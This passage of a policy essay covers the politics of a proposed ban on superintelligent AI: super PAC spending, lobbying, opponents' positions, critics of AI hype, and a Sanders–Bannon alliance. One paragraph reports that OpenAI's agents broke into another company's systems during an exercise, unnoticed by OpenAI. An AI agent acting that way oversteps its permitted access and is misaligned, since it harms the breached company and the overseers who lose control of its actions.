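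The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for lighter rules. In the November general election, Leading the Future spent the most in a competitive race on a Republican in South Carolina, who lost despite its $4.8 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Most Republicans either side backed in close races lost, but Republicans generally did badly that night, so this is weak evidence that AI money backfired.

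Lobbying between elections may matter more. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though many probably worked on other subjects. ControlAI had about one person briefing Congress. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The campaigners have mostly persuaded backbenchers, who don't run departments as ministers do.

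### What the opponents would accept

Most organised opponents of a ban accept some rules. In 2025 two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against California's disclosure law for frontier AI. The association mainly wants one national framework instead of fifty state ones. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told Fortune in June that it was too early to say whether either network's election strategy had worked.

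David Sacks also disliked state AI laws while he led AI policy at the White House, and Leading the Future planned from the start to follow his approach, according to Fortune (2025). In a December 2025 order, Trump told Sacks to help draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but spare those on child safety. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia refused, attacked the super PACs and won a seat in the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

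Defenders of open models worry instead that strict rules would leave AI to a few large companies. In October 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised an open statement that called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signers included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones. The American bill would affect this group most, because it would forbid people to possess some models they have already downloaded.

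| Group | Opposes | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Strict rules and separate state laws | Light national rules that override the states |
| Consumer Technology Association | Separate state laws | One national framework |
| David Sacks | State laws that burden developers | A national standard, with state child safety laws left alone |
| Defenders of open models, such as Jeremy Howard | Licenses that restrict who can build or publish models | Laws against harmful uses |
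| Public First | A federal freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards | Stronger safeguards, short of a ban |

Andreessen goes further than most, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI could prevent deaths. Someone who believes that has little reason to compromise on the length of a pause.

### Why many critics of AI hype stay away

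Many researchers who study the harms of existing AI have kept their distance from campaigns about superintelligence, although some in the field want companies to give up on AGI altogether. Their reasons are clearest in a reply to the 2023 pause letter. The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and four of the paper's co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days.

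They wrote that AI's harms "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". In their view, talk of a machine escaping control draws attention away from the company that built it. They also thought the letter advertised the products it warned about, and said concern should not focus on "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly treat predictions of both paradise and doom as hype.

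The four authors also distrusted the people behind the letter, which they linked to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru would have reason to worry that a ban written by such people would leave today's surveillance, underpaid data work and biased hiring tools untouched. The October 2025 statement would leave them untouched, because it covers only systems that do not exist yet.

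Some campaigners for a ban don't want to merge with people working on other AI issues either. Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if ControlAI's staff spend time on "job loss", "AI ethics" or "autonomous weapons". They fear that a public with only a vague dislike of AI would settle for weak laws. They may be right, but this focus gives researchers who have long worked on biased algorithms no reason to join.

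The hype argument has lost some force since 2023, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and people can object to that without believing in digital minds. The argument about responsibility has held up better, because OpenAI chose to run the exercise and failed to notice the break-in. Both camps can cite the incident without accepting each other's forecasts.

Some critics have already joined the campaigners. Gary Marcus, who has long mocked the industry's claims, signed the 2023 letter. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on rights and accountability, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the consumer group Public Citizen is suing to stop frontier development. Mitchell's 2025 paper with three colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argues for a different kind of ban, on the grounds that the risks to people grow as they give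 agents more control. Such a ban would cover agents already on sale, so in one respect it is stricter than a ban on superintelligence.

### Where left and right agree, and where they split

Sanders told the September assembly that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". Bannon, who spoke next, said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both men distrust a few rich, unelected companies and speak for people who expect to lose work. The alliance is easy to maintain while its members only have to agree on what they oppose.

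Sanders and Bannon disagree most openly about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party first and turn to rules at home afterwards (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to a discussion in April. A treaty requires Chinese officials and inspectors to take part, so Bannon's supporters might abandon the campaign just as it began to succeed.

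The two sides share a concern about jobs but disagree about remedies. In June Sanders introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Bannon, who fears that workers will end up living on handouts, might see the fund as a step in that direction. The fund would also give the public a financial interest in the companies that Sanders wants to restrain.

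Some religious supporters of a ban, such as Johnnie Moore, think building a superhuman mind is wrong in itself, and this matters more to them than wages or safety. A union might drop its support for a ban in return for job guarantees, but these would not satisfy Moore.

A new federal department could divide them too, because many conservatives distrust agencies and would not want a future Democratic president to control one with power over AI. Not all conservatives object. Josh Hawley's 2023 framework with Richard Blumenthal would have created an independent licensing body, although their 2025 bill assigned testing to the existing Department of Energy. Putting the new powers there, or in another agency that Republicans already fund, would probably be a smaller concession for Sanders and Casar than giving up the ban.
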